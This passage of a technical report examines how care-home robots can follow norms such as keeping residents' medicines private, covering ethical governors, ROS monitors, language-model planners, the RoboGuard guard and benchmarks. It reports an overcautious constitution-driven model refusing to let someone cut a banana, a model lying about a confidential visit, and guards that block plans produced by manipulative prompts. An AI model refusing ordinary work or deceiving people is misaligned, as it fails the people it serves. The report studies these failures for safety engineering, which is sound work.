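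A resident asks about her tablet while her neighbour's son is in the room. The planner rejects every plan that uses speech but accepts one that uses the screen, because nothing in the domain connects the screen with what the son learns. This is worse than an occasional oversight because the norm rules out actions whose effects were declared properly, and so pushes the planner towards actions whose effects were not.

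If an action's description omits something a norm depends on, a plan can pass every check and still lead a person to complain. A missing precondition is usually less serious, because the step fails when the robot tries it. To prevent such complaints, the goal manager could hold back each new action until its author has answered a few questions based on the home's norms, such as whether the action reveals information, enters a room or records people. Where an answer is missing, the planner should assume the worst. The robot would then be unable to use some harmless actions, such as dimming the lights, until someone supplies the answers.

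#### A component that stops halfway through a plan

Suppose the robot moves a resident's walking frame to mop under it, and the arm program crashes before the robot puts the frame back. The registry reports that the program is gone, and the goal manager removes the arm's actions from the domain. But the robot is still following the old plan, so it waits for a reply from the arm program while the resident is stuck in her chair.

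The registry's notice can trigger a check of whether any remaining step needs an action that is no longer available. If one does, the goal manager requests another plan, and if no other plan exists, it calls a nurse. The call should not depend on the speech program, which may have crashed too. When the arm program restarts, the robot must look at the gripper again before continuing, because the frame may have fallen.

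The robot can also reduce the risk by confirming that the arm program is responding before it takes the frame away. The program could still crash after this check, so the robot also needs a way to call for help.

#### A context label that is out of date

The facts behind a plan can change before the robot acts, and separate components make the delay longer. Suppose the camera program processes two pictures a second and reports a visitor only after detecting the visitor in three consecutive pictures. The report then arrives between 1 and 1.5 seconds after the visitor walks in, which is long enough for the robot to name a tablet. The planner's record for that moment shows no visitor, even though the camera's pictures show one in the doorway.

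One remedy is to timestamp every fact and let the speech program name a medicine only if a very recent report shows that no visitor is present. The program must also be able to stop mid-sentence. Neither measure removes the camera's delay, so the robot would do better to close the door before a sensitive conversation.

In their 2016 proposal for DIARC, Sarathy and colleagues describe a program that compares each action with stored situations before the robot takes it, and changes the action if the closest match is a moral violation. In their example, a robot is about to bring a knife to someone from behind. The closest match is an attack with a baseball bat, so the program adds a spoken warning. The closest match is then a person who warns others while carrying a hot saucepan, so the robot can go ahead.

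This was a worked example in a position paper, so it doesn't show how often the comparison picks the right situation. Such a check can catch an outdated context, but it is still a one-step check.

#### Two permitted acts that break a norm together

Suppose one program reads medicine labels and passes the text to other programs. A second program speaks any text it receives, to help residents with poor sight. Each action is permitted on its own. But if a resident holds up her bottle while a visitor is present, the two programs together name her medicine aloud and break N1.

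Each program's log contains only permitted acts, so someone has to compare the two logs to find the violation. The planner may also miss it, because it doesn't yet have the robot's spoken text when it makes the plan.

A remedy is to mark information where it enters the robot and keep the mark attached:

```
read-label(bottle):  the resulting text is marked "medical"
norm:  always not (visitor-present and say(text) and medical(text))
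```

Every program that changes the text has to copy the mark to its output. If a program shortens the label to "your heart tablet" and drops the mark, the robot will say those words in front of the visitor. A designer could prevent this by marking everything a program produces after it receives medical text, but then the robot might be unable to say "good morning" after reading a label.

### Where the norm check can sit

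Designers can put the check in the central planner, inside each component, or in a separate layer that every command must pass through before it reaches the motors. For N1, that layer has to cover every output, not just the motors, because the robot reveals medicines through its loudspeaker and screen.

| Failure | Central planner | Inside each component | Separate layer before the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
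| Undeclared effect | Misses it | Catches it if the component's author allowed for the norm | Catches it if the layer can work out what the output does |
| Component stops during a plan | Can find another plan, if something triggers a request | Cannot help, because the component has gone | Can halt the robot but not finish the task |
| Outdated context | Misses it unless the robot replans | Catches it if the facts are recent | Catches it if the facts are recent |
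| Two permitted acts that break a norm together | Catches it if one plan contains both acts and their effects | Misses it | Catches it if both acts pass through the layer |
| Early step that forces a later violation | Catches it | Misses it | Usually misses it |

No single position for a norm check covers every case in the table. Checking in the planner and again just before the outputs covers most of them. A check inside a component is useful when only that component has the necessary information, such as the exact words the robot is about to speak.

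A check that runs later has less information about what an action means. The planner works with "name the tablet", but a layer directly in front of the loudspeaker receives only sound. Commands sent to that layer therefore need labels describing what they do, and the person writing the labels can make the same omissions as whoever wrote the screen program.

#### Ethical governors

The best-known separate layer is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that the governor is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

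The governor intercepts any command that involves lethal force. It turns information about the situation into logical statements and compares them with prohibitions and obligations. If the command breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. The researchers assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately and supplied this information in their test scenarios, so they did not test the perception that the governor's reasoning depends on.

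The 2020 survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* lists two other options in Arkin's architecture. Ethical behavioural control constrains the robot's plans, and an ethical adaptor changes an unethical action into an ethical one. In the care home, an adaptor could replace the name of a medicine with "your tablet" instead of silencing the robot.

In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face and lead carers to misread how a patient feels. This governor monitors the conversation between patient and carer and makes the robot step in when someone's dignity is at risk.

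It has six rules. Four prohibit the patient from yelling, swearing, interrupting or withdrawing into silence. The other two are obligations to stay until the end of the session and to keep everyone safe. The rule on yelling applies when the patient's voice stays, for a set time, a set amount louder than its average over the first few minutes. The rule on staying uses a pressure sensor in the seat and applies only after a delay, since the patient may just be shifting position.

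Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes evaluating the design through interviews in which people aged 60 or over watch videos of simulated interventions and say whether the robot responded appropriately. These interviews can show whether people accept the interventions, but not whether the sensors detect yelling or silence correctly.

Dennis and Fisher point out that most of the systems they surveyed only veto or rank what another program suggests. A veto can enforce N1 by blocking a sentence, but it cannot enforce N2, because blocking actions will not make the robot go to resident A's room. Enforcing obligations requires a program that can propose actions, such as a planner.

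#### Winfield's simulation layer

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a layer that simulates every possible next action, along with the movements of people nearby, to predict the outcome before the robot acts. Under the rule in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014), if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the human in the least danger.

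*Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) illustrates the rule with a robot and a person both heading for a hole, and rates the danger from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).

| Robot's next action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

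The robot goes right and bumps into the person at low speed, because every other action lets her fall. A list of forbidden actions that included collisions would have prevented the rescue.

The researchers tested the rule with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole, using a second robot as a stand-in for the person. The first robot intercepted the stand-in every time. When they added another stand-in, the robot saved both in 3 of 33 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14, although there was enough time to save one. Videos of the failures showed the robot starting towards one stand-in, then turning round when it detected the other.

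Winfield and colleagues explain that the robot had no lasting memory of its decisions. They think always sticking to the first decision would be just as bad. One compromise would let the robot change course only if the new choice is clearly better after counting the time lost by turning. Without some such rule, a care-home robot could go back and forth in the corridor while two residents wait for help.

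Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, repeated the idea with two humanoid Nao robots, one of which again stood in for a person. About once a second, their "Ethical Layer" did the following:

1. It inferred from the direction of the stand-in's gaze which of two places it was walking to.
2. It listed up to five places where the robot could go: the two destinations and three points along the stand-in's path.
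3. For each, it predicted where both would end up, assuming that they walked in straight lines and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.
4. It scored how safe each of them would be at the end, and sent the robot to the best place if the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

The score depends on the final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous place:

```
safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 · (d − 0.25)))
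```

At 25 centimetres the score is 0.5, and at 50 centimetres it is about 0.92. If the stand-in was safe and had given no order, the layer added the two scores together. Otherwise, it counted only the stand-in's score.

Four experiments tested whether this produced the ranking in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which human safety comes before obedience and obedience before the robot's own safety. When nobody was at risk and the robot had no orders, it avoided the dangerous place, but it went there when ordered to. When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot blocked its way. If the robot had been ordered to go elsewhere, it still blocked the stand-in first and then carried out the order.

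The conditions were much easier than those in a care home. Overhead cameras supplied everyone's position, and the researchers specified which place was dangerous. The stand-in moved no more than about 3 centimetres in the second between checks, while a person walking at a metre per second would cover a metre.

Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation can predict collisions but is unlikely to be enough to judge privacy within small groups such as families and health workers. N1 requires this kind of judgment. Dennis and Fisher propose a central "arbiter" that makes the ethical decision using evidence from several programs, each responsible for one concern. In the care home, one program could simulate movement, another could keep track of who is within earshot, and a third could store promises.

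#### Separate or built in?

Vanderelst and Winfield give five reasons for keeping the check in a separate layer. Different robots can use the same layer, and it can stop an action at the last moment. People can examine it separately from the rest of the robot, and *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes formal proofs about a version of Winfield's layer. The layer can be replaced when circumstances change. It has all the data behind each decision, so it can explain what it did. Vanderelst and Winfield concede that, in principle, the same functions could be spread across the robot's existing programs.

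Scheutz argues for building moral competence deeply into the architecture. His case is strongest for tasks other than blocking actions. For example, a separate layer can stop a sentence that names a medicine, but the language program can find another way of answering the resident only if it also has the norm. The two approaches are compatible, because a robot can use its norms throughout and still have a small, independent check at the end.

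That final check has to be reliable. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a small language model to estimate, from a written description, the probability that a task is ethically unsafe. If a risk score based on that estimate reaches a threshold, a robot arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

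The model classified about 73% of 2,782 descriptions correctly, but it missed about a third of the unacceptable ones (419 of 1,285). Its errors on new examples also grew as training continued, a sign that it was memorising the training set. Even an accurate version would have trouble with N1, because the description "tell the resident what her tablet is" is the same whether or not a visitor is present.

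### Monitors for ROS

Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is middleware like ADE. Several research groups have built monitors for ROS that intercept messages between programs and check them against formal rules. An early example, ROSRV, generated its monitors from the rules. ROSMonitoring later separated the part that intercepts messages from the "oracle", the program that checks them, so people can write rules in whatever formal language suits them.

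Earlier versions of ROSMonitoring handled individual messages. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends it to long-running tasks such as driving to a room. In ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, each such task uses five message channels, which start the task, cancel it, return its result, and report its progress and status. The monitor uses an identifier in the messages to group those from the same task.

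Blocking a message doesn't always prevent the action. If the monitor discarded a forbidden request, the program that sent it would wait for a reply, so the monitor sends back a refusal instead. Once a task is running, the monitor has to send a cancellation, because blocking the task's progress reports doesn't stop the robot.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the monitor on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper. Separate programs controlled driving and arm movement, and neither took account of what the other was doing. The monitor enforced three rules:

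- The robot may start driving only if the arm is folded or in a carrying position.
- While the robot is driving, it must reject new arm movements.
- While the robot is driving, it must reject requests to open the gripper.

Each act is acceptable on its own, as with the label reader and the speech program. Without the monitor, the robot moved its arm while driving in one scenario and dropped a box on the way in another. With the monitor, it refused both requests and kept driving. The driving and arm software didn't have to change.

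Neither scenario tested a forbidden attempt to start driving, and the rules seem to leave a gap there. If the arm receives a command while the robot is standing still, and a driving request arrives before the arm has visibly moved, both requests pass. A fourth rule against starting to drive during an arm movement would close the gap. Rules that forbid two acts together therefore have to cover the case where either act starts first.

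To measure how much monitoring slows a system, the researchers used millions of very short computing tasks. Monitoring made a typical run about 6.5 times as slow, but it added only about 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, which hardly matters for a 40-second drive. The oracle approved everything without evaluating a rule, so checking real norms would take longer. The tasks also ran one at a time, and simultaneous tasks could delay one another because all the checks share one connection.

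These were safety rules, but a moral norm could take the same form. For N1, the monitor would reject a request to speak marked text while a visitor is present. The oracle would need a reliable report of whether a visitor is present, which is harder to obtain than the angle of an arm joint.

The monitor also covers only the programs and channels listed in its configuration before launch. If a technician installs the label reader a week later, its messages bypass the monitor until someone adds them. ADE's registry announces new components but doesn't check what they do while running. A robot in a care home would benefit from having both the monitor and the registry, with each announcement prompting an update to the monitor's configuration before the new component may act.

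The designer also has to decide what happens if the monitor crashes. If all commands pass through it, the robot presumably stops. Stopping is good for N1 but bad if a resident is waiting for help, so the robot should have a way to call staff that doesn't pass through the monitor.

### Who may add norms

In the system by Jackson and colleagues, people enter the norms in advance, but components can also add norms while the robot is running. For example, a program that controls the robot's arm could add a norm about the arm's movements, and a program that learns norms could add the ones it has learned. The paper doesn't describe any limit on which norms a component may add, or a way to settle conflicts between norms.

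In their encoding, a permission produces no constraint, so a component cannot cancel N1 by adding a permission. But it can add a ban so broad that the planner finds no plan for anything. It can also add an obligation that forces the robot's plans to include an act, such as recording video whenever someone is in the room.

Conflicts can arise even when every author means well. Suppose the label reader has the norm "when a resident asks about a label, reading it aloud is obligatory", which is reasonable for people with poor sight. If a resident asks while a visitor is present, this norm requires what N1 forbids. The planner then can't find a plan for any task, even fetching a glass of water, until the visitor leaves or the request lapses.

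The goal manager should therefore check a component's norms against the existing ones before they take effect, using the kind of tool described earlier for SLEEC rules. The care home's staff should settle any conflicts, because the component's author doesn't know the home. It also seems sensible to let components restrict their own actions but to require a person's approval for obligations and for norms about other components. Even self-restrictions can cause trouble, however. For example, a speech program with a norm against talking at night could leave the robot unable to answer a resident who has fallen.

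The robot should also record where each norm came from. A limit on the arm's speed can be deleted along with the arm program, but a resident's wish to keep her door closed must be kept even if the program that learned it is removed. Shim and Arkin store each rule with its source, a description and a flag that shows whether it is active, so people can switch off a rule without deleting it.

A yes-or-no check gives the robot little help when norms conflict. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a module checks each possible action against the rules and writes the identifiers of any broken rules to a shared store. The robot also considers expert opinions and how each action affects the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. One of its two rules forbids disobeying the user, and the other requires a report to the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but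 doesn't take her medicine. If she tells the robot not to report it, every option breaks a rule. The robot can still compare the options because the store records which rule each one breaks.

Similar information can prevent a deadlock between two checks. Suppose the planner's facts are out of date and it proposes naming a tablet, which the final layer vetoes because a visitor is present. If the layer returns only a rejection, the planner may propose the same plan again. Vanderelst and Winfield's design includes a feedback loop that uses the predicted outcome to generate better alternatives, such as warning someone before opening a door that would hit them. For N1, the layer should return the fact that caused the veto, so the planner can look for a plan that takes the resident somewhere private.

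## Using a language model as the planner

The planners described so far need a person to write a planning domain and put the norms into its terms. A language model can instead write a plan from a request such as "take resident A her lunch" and a list of the robot's actions, and the care home can give it N1 as an ordinary English sentence. A vision-language model, which also accepts images, can also use pictures from the robot's camera.

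*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system built this way. One model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks to people and plans tasks that last several minutes. It passes each step to another model, which turns images and words into movements. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare, so a care home presumably could not yet use the system to hand over medicine, one of the tasks in this report's example.

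This convenience means giving up the guarantee of a solver-based planner, which returns only plans that satisfy every constraint it was given. A language model writes a plan piece by piece, choosing text that is likely to come next given its prompt. Including N1 in the prompt makes a compliant plan more likely, but nothing in the model checks that the plan complies.

Designers have tried putting the norms in the prompt, having a language model translate them into formulas for a solver, and checking the model's plans with a separate guard.

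### Norms in the prompt

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a list of plain-language rules at the start of a model's prompt a "constitution". The researchers, from Google DeepMind, generated constitutions from pictures of everyday scenes:

1. Take a picture from the camera of a robot or a person doing an ordinary task.
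2. Have a model suggest an edit that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and have an image generator carry it out.
3. Have the model write good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. Merge the rules, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones.
5. Have the model imagine a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule, and repeat.

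A robot surgeon that strictly followed Asimov's First Law, which forbids injuring a human, might refuse to perform a life-saving operation. The amended law requires it to minimise harm. Using a language model automates the search for missing exceptions, but finds only those the model can generate.

The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can judge if an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some situations come from edited pictures and others from hospital records of injuries. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements. If the model has a constitution, it instead judges whether the instruction violates it. In "reversed" runs, the researchers also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying any constitution, to find out how much the written rules contribute by themselves. These results are for Gemini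 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal score | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, that constitution added only about four points, and a two-line one did slightly better. Even this gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution was tested with a vaguer question. Long, specific rules helped most when the model's own judgement was unreliable. This makes sense, since a model can apply a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" without judging what is good.

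A constitution can also make a robot too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. One generated constitution includes a rule to respect people's privacy. A care-home robot could misread that rule in the same way and refuse to tell a resident who is alone in her room what her own tablet is. N1 is a better rule for the prompt because it specifies when the ban applies.

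Conflicts between rules are harder to notice in a prompt than in a set of formal norms. If two formal norms conflict, the planner finds no plan, so someone has to investigate. A language model can follow one rule and ignore the other without reporting the conflict. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions may contain conflicts and recommend that people review them before use.

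In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Google DeepMind extended the benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models follow safety instructions written for a particular robot body, for example by pointing only to objects that the robot may pick up. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, no model reasoned adequately about such limits, and models understood danger better in text than in video. Small models that can run on the robot itself also scored lower than large ones. A care home that wants to keep its camera images in the building may have to use one of these small models.

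In July 2026, Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) says that ASIMOV-Agentic's coverage includes how far the robot can reach, how much it can carry, and whether it should stop or continue. These topics have much more to do with physical safety than with norms like N1 and N2.

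### Following a household's own rules

*LUDIUS* has a model control a simulated household robot, whereas the original ASIMOV questions have it judge an instruction. The model uses commands such as "say", "knock" and "pick up", and receives a 360-degree picture and whatever the residents say. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes, 100 of them about the norms of a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The household's rules are in the prompt.

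Where possible, a program scores each episode from the robot's actions and the final positions of objects. A language model judges replies when the score depends on their meaning. It separately judges whether the robot was aiming at an appropriate response, even if the robot failed to carry it out. The table shows results for the 100 episodes on norms.

| Model | Passed | Aimed at an appropriate response |
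|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 56% |

GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, often wrote a reply without using the "say" command, so the residents heard nothing. Part of its low score therefore comes from trouble operating the robot. The newer models also failed some episodes because the robot didn't finish the task, though it broke no rule.

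In another part of the benchmark, a rule much like N3 requires the robot to knock and get permission before entering a closed private room. A resident sends the robot to ask someone in such a room about dinner. If that person tells it not to come in, it has to ask from the doorway. Refusing the errand counts as a failure, so a model cannot pass by doing nothing.

Norms about who may know what seem harder for models to follow. In one episode, Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Her husband Arthur asks whether a friend is coming, and wants the guest towel put out if so. GPT-6 Astra suggested that he check with Margaret and left the towel alone. Gemma 4 31B lied that it knew of no visit, and GPT-4o moved the towel to get it ready. Across six models, the skill that covers such secrets was among the three with the lowest pass rates, between 63% and 68%.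 N1 also depends on who may know what, so a high score on serving customs is weak evidence that a model would follow it.

A model could pass the Seollal episodes by knowing Korean customs and ignoring the rules in its prompt. The reversal test mentioned earlier checks for this. One of the reversed rules required the robot to hand things to an elder with one hand instead of two. Seven models attempted the test's 11 episodes, giving 77 model-episode pairs. The analysis covers the 57 pairs that passed under the original rules, and 56 of those also passed under the reversed rules. In the remaining pair, Gemini 4 Argon kept searching its memory until it ran out of permitted calls.

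This is good evidence that the successful runs depended on the rules supplied. It doesn't show that models follow reversed rules 98% of the time, because the analysis leaves out the cases that were difficult for them. GPT-4o, for example, contributed only one of the 57 pairs.

The rest of the benchmark has limits too. It tests rules that somebody has stated, and the norms come from one family's customs. The residents are simulated, and their reactions are mostly scripted. Before each episode, every model receives a history in which the robot behaved correctly, so its own earlier mistakes never cause problems later. All the authors work for LUDO Robotics, and some also work for KRAFTON, so an independent test would be useful.

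### Translating norms for a solver

A language model can instead translate the norms into formulas and leave the planning to a solver. For example, *EvoPlan* used a language model to propose temporal-logic constraints. The solver's plans always satisfy the formulas, but the formulas may not mean what the people who stated the norms intended.

For example, a model translating a promise to be back by half past three might leave out the deadline, as in the faulty first attempt described earlier. A translation can also use the wrong names. If the planning domain has the fact "visitor-present" and the model writes "guest-nearby", the ban on naming medicines may never apply. A program can catch this mistake by rejecting any name that isn't in the domain, but that check won't catch a missing deadline.

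One remedy is to test each formula on a few short plans before the robot uses it. For N2, somebody would write one plan in which the robot returns at 15:20 and another in which it returns at 15:40, then check that the formula accepts only the first. People who cannot read temporal logic could still write these plans. The care home has to test each norm's formula only once, whereas the model has to interpret a norm in a prompt every time the robot plans.

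*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that combines language models with formal methods. Some systems make the model write in a narrow formal language, so a program can check whether a plan is feasible and catch things the model has invented. The paper's main criticism is that people typically have to list the safety constraints by hand, which doesn't work well in places nobody has described in advance.

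### A guard that grounds rules in the scene

Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard, which turns general rules into constraints for the robot's current scene and checks each proposed plan against them. It can work with different language-model planners because it needs only their plans and a description of the robot's functions.

Before the robot starts work, a designer gives the guard a few general rules in English and that description. While the robot is running, the guard does the following:

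1. It receives a map of the scene, written as a graph. The graph lists regions and objects (including people), which regions connect, and which objects the robot can reach from each region.
2. A language model goes through the rules one at a time and writes a temporal-logic formula for each rule that matters in this scene. This model never receives the user's request, so the user cannot talk it out of a rule.
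3. A program joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
4. The program runs the proposed plan through the automaton, one action at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, the guard returns the safety formula in place of the plan.

Every formula uses the robot's actions applied to things on the map, such as "goto(region_1)". The plan uses the same terms, so the program can compare it with the formulas without another language model.

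In the care home, the general rule could be to respect residents' medical privacy. Suppose the map shows a visitor in the lounge and nobody but the resident in her room. The guard might then write:

```
always not say-medicine(lounge)
```

The automaton checks the whole plan, not only the next step, before the robot sets off. If the planner proposes to fetch the medicine list and read it out in the lounge, the automaton rejects the plan, but it accepts a plan to read the list in the resident's room.

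The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled robot, using rules about privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. It blocked nearly all the harmful plans that manipulative prompts had produced and allowed all the harmless tasks, such as finding objects. This is useful, but blocking a plan to hit someone is easier than recognising that a visitor shouldn't hear the name of a medicine.

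Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot's final plan always satisfies the guard's formulas. They don't prove that the formulas are right, and the guard failed because some weren't. It missed constraints that involved time or subtle meanings, such as the fact that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. N2 involves time, and the map can't represent promises, so the guard would need a separate record of what the robot had agreed to do.

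The guard also depends on an accurate map. In one run, the robot's map had no people on it at first, so the guard wrote no constraint about them until the robot detected someone. Similarly, the guard would write no formula for N1 if the robot had not detected the visitor. The planner and the guard both used GPT-4o in these tests, so they may overlook the same things even though they receive different prompts.

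The three designs fail in different places:

| | Norms in the prompt | Translation for a solver | Scene-grounded guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the plan | Language model | Solver | Language model |
| When the model interprets the norm | Whenever it plans | Once, before use | When the scene changes |
| What is certain | Nothing | The plan satisfies the formulas | An accepted plan satisfies the formulas |
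| Likely failure | The model overlooks or misreads the norm | A formula has the wrong meaning | The guard writes no formula for a norm that applies |

### Norms that nobody states

Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models only partly make up for incomplete rulebooks, even though they were trained on a great deal of text about how people behave.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. Each task has a planning domain in PDDL, the language described earlier, in which some actions are dangerous under certain conditions. For example, putting a knife on the table is dangerous if a child is near the table, so the safe plan is to put the knife in a drawer and close it. The researchers removed the danger conditions before giving each task to a model, then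 used a program with the full information to check whether the model's plan reached the goal and whether it triggered a danger.

In a test of 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of them but produced a dangerous plan on more than 28%. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best: 81.4% of its valid plans were safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

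The researchers separated the ability to plan from the tendency to avoid danger, which they could measure even when a plan didn't work. Among 18 open models, the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with size. The share that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%. Multiplying the two numbers gives a good estimate of how often a model's plan is both valid and safe:

```
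Llama 3.1 405B:  0.525 valid × 0.520 avoiding danger = 0.27
```

Larger open models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. GPT-5 and two Gemini models avoided danger more often, in 71% to 81% of tasks. All three are proprietary and reason at length before answering. Neither feature was enough on its own, since other proprietary models and open reasoning models avoided danger in less than 57% of tasks.

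Models did particularly badly on social norms. In one task, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. Tasks involving privacy and social norms made up 18.4% of the tasks that were easiest for models to do safely, and 40.0% of the hardest. Longer plans don't explain this, since tasks about norms took fewer actions on average (4.3) than tasks about physical dangers (5.2).

When the researchers in the same study added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to a task, the share of plans that were both valid and safe fell by 37.9%. A care-home robot might do worse for the same reason if it gives its planner every action of every installed program. The goal manager could reduce this risk by listing only the actions that the current task might need.

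*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use norms to understand which object a person means. For example, if someone who is cooking asks for "the mug" and there is one clean mug and two dirty ones, they probably want the clean one. If they were cleaning, they would more likely mean a dirty one.

The researchers wrote 120 such scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object the norm favoured got the most votes or tied for the most, then used a program to produce 9,000 variations. They gave each scene to twelve models in three forms: words alone, words with a description in formal logic, and words with both the logic and a list of the norms.

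| Model | Words only | With formal description | With norms as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

The twelve models averaged about 44% without the norms and 70.5% with them. The formal description made little difference on average, so the models' main problem was lacking the norm, not an unclear account of the scene. Llama 3 3B, one of the smallest, did badly even with the list of norms.

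People disagreed about many of these scenes, so the 57% doesn't measure GPT-4.1's ignorance. Depending on the norm, people picked the favoured object alone in only 31% to 65% of their answers. Once the norms were in the prompt, GPT-4.1 just had to apply a given rule, and it did that more consistently than people had agreed on the answer. The test also didn't allow questions. If a resident asks for "the glass" and two are plausible, a real robot can ask which one she means.

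### Why stated norms are easier

Abrams and colleagues tested the same models on the same scenes with and without the norms. Their study is therefore better evidence of the difference the norms make than a comparison between *LUDIUS* and DESPITE, which used different models and tasks. *NormAct* made a similar comparison with images, and its planners followed unstated norms in only about a quarter of trials.

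With N1 in the prompt, the model only has to check for a visitor. Without N1, nothing in a request to tell a resident about her tablet indicates that the man in the other chair matters, so the model has to notice him, connect his presence with medical privacy and give privacy more weight than the request.

Abrams and colleagues suggest that models may never have learned some norms properly, because people seldom write down what everyone takes for granted, such as not using a stranger's toothbrush. This is probably only part of the explanation. On the ASIMOV questions, an older model matched human judgements more than 80% of the time without being given any rules, when the question focused on one instruction. Models may have learned many norms that they fail to apply when planning.

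If so, having the model list potentially relevant norms and facts before it plans should help. RoboGuard does something similar when it works through its general rules for each scene. This step would not supply a home's local norms, though.

### What a formal planner still adds

The best language models now find valid plans for almost all of the DESPITE tasks, so planning ability is no longer a strong reason to prefer a solver for such short tasks. A stronger reason is that a program can check every step against the written norms. Zhang and colleagues' checker could identify every plan that broke a danger condition, because it had those conditions and the models did not.

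A solver without the conditions would be no safer, and might well choose the table over the drawer because that plan is shorter. Formal planning guarantees compliance only with norms and effects that somebody has written down, so a language model is still useful for suggesting any that were left out.

A robot can combine a language model with formal norms by using the model to generate a plan and a separate program to check it against the norms. If the plan fails, the program returns the norm and the step that broke it, and the model generates another plan. Each check is quick, so there is time for a few attempts. Information beyond the written norms, such as signs that a resident is upset, can still influence the plans the model generates.

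If the language model keeps failing to find a plan, it may have missed one, or none may exist. The model may output that the task is impossible, but that isn't proof. A solver can prove that no plan exists up to a given length and return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all be met, as the reason.

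## Testing whether the robot follows its norms

A care home has to decide when its robot is ready to work among residents. Watching it for an afternoon isn't enough, because alarms are rare and there may be no visitor in the room when a resident asks about her tablets. Developers can first prove some properties of the decision module, the program that chooses between plans. They then have to test the whole robot, including its cameras and speech.

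### Proving what the decision module chooses

A model checker is a program that explores every state another program can reach and checks whether a temporal-logic formula holds throughout. If it doesn't, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the program that violates the formula.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used this method on an agent that receives several plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. A policy ranks the principles by how serious it is to violate them. The researchers proved that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

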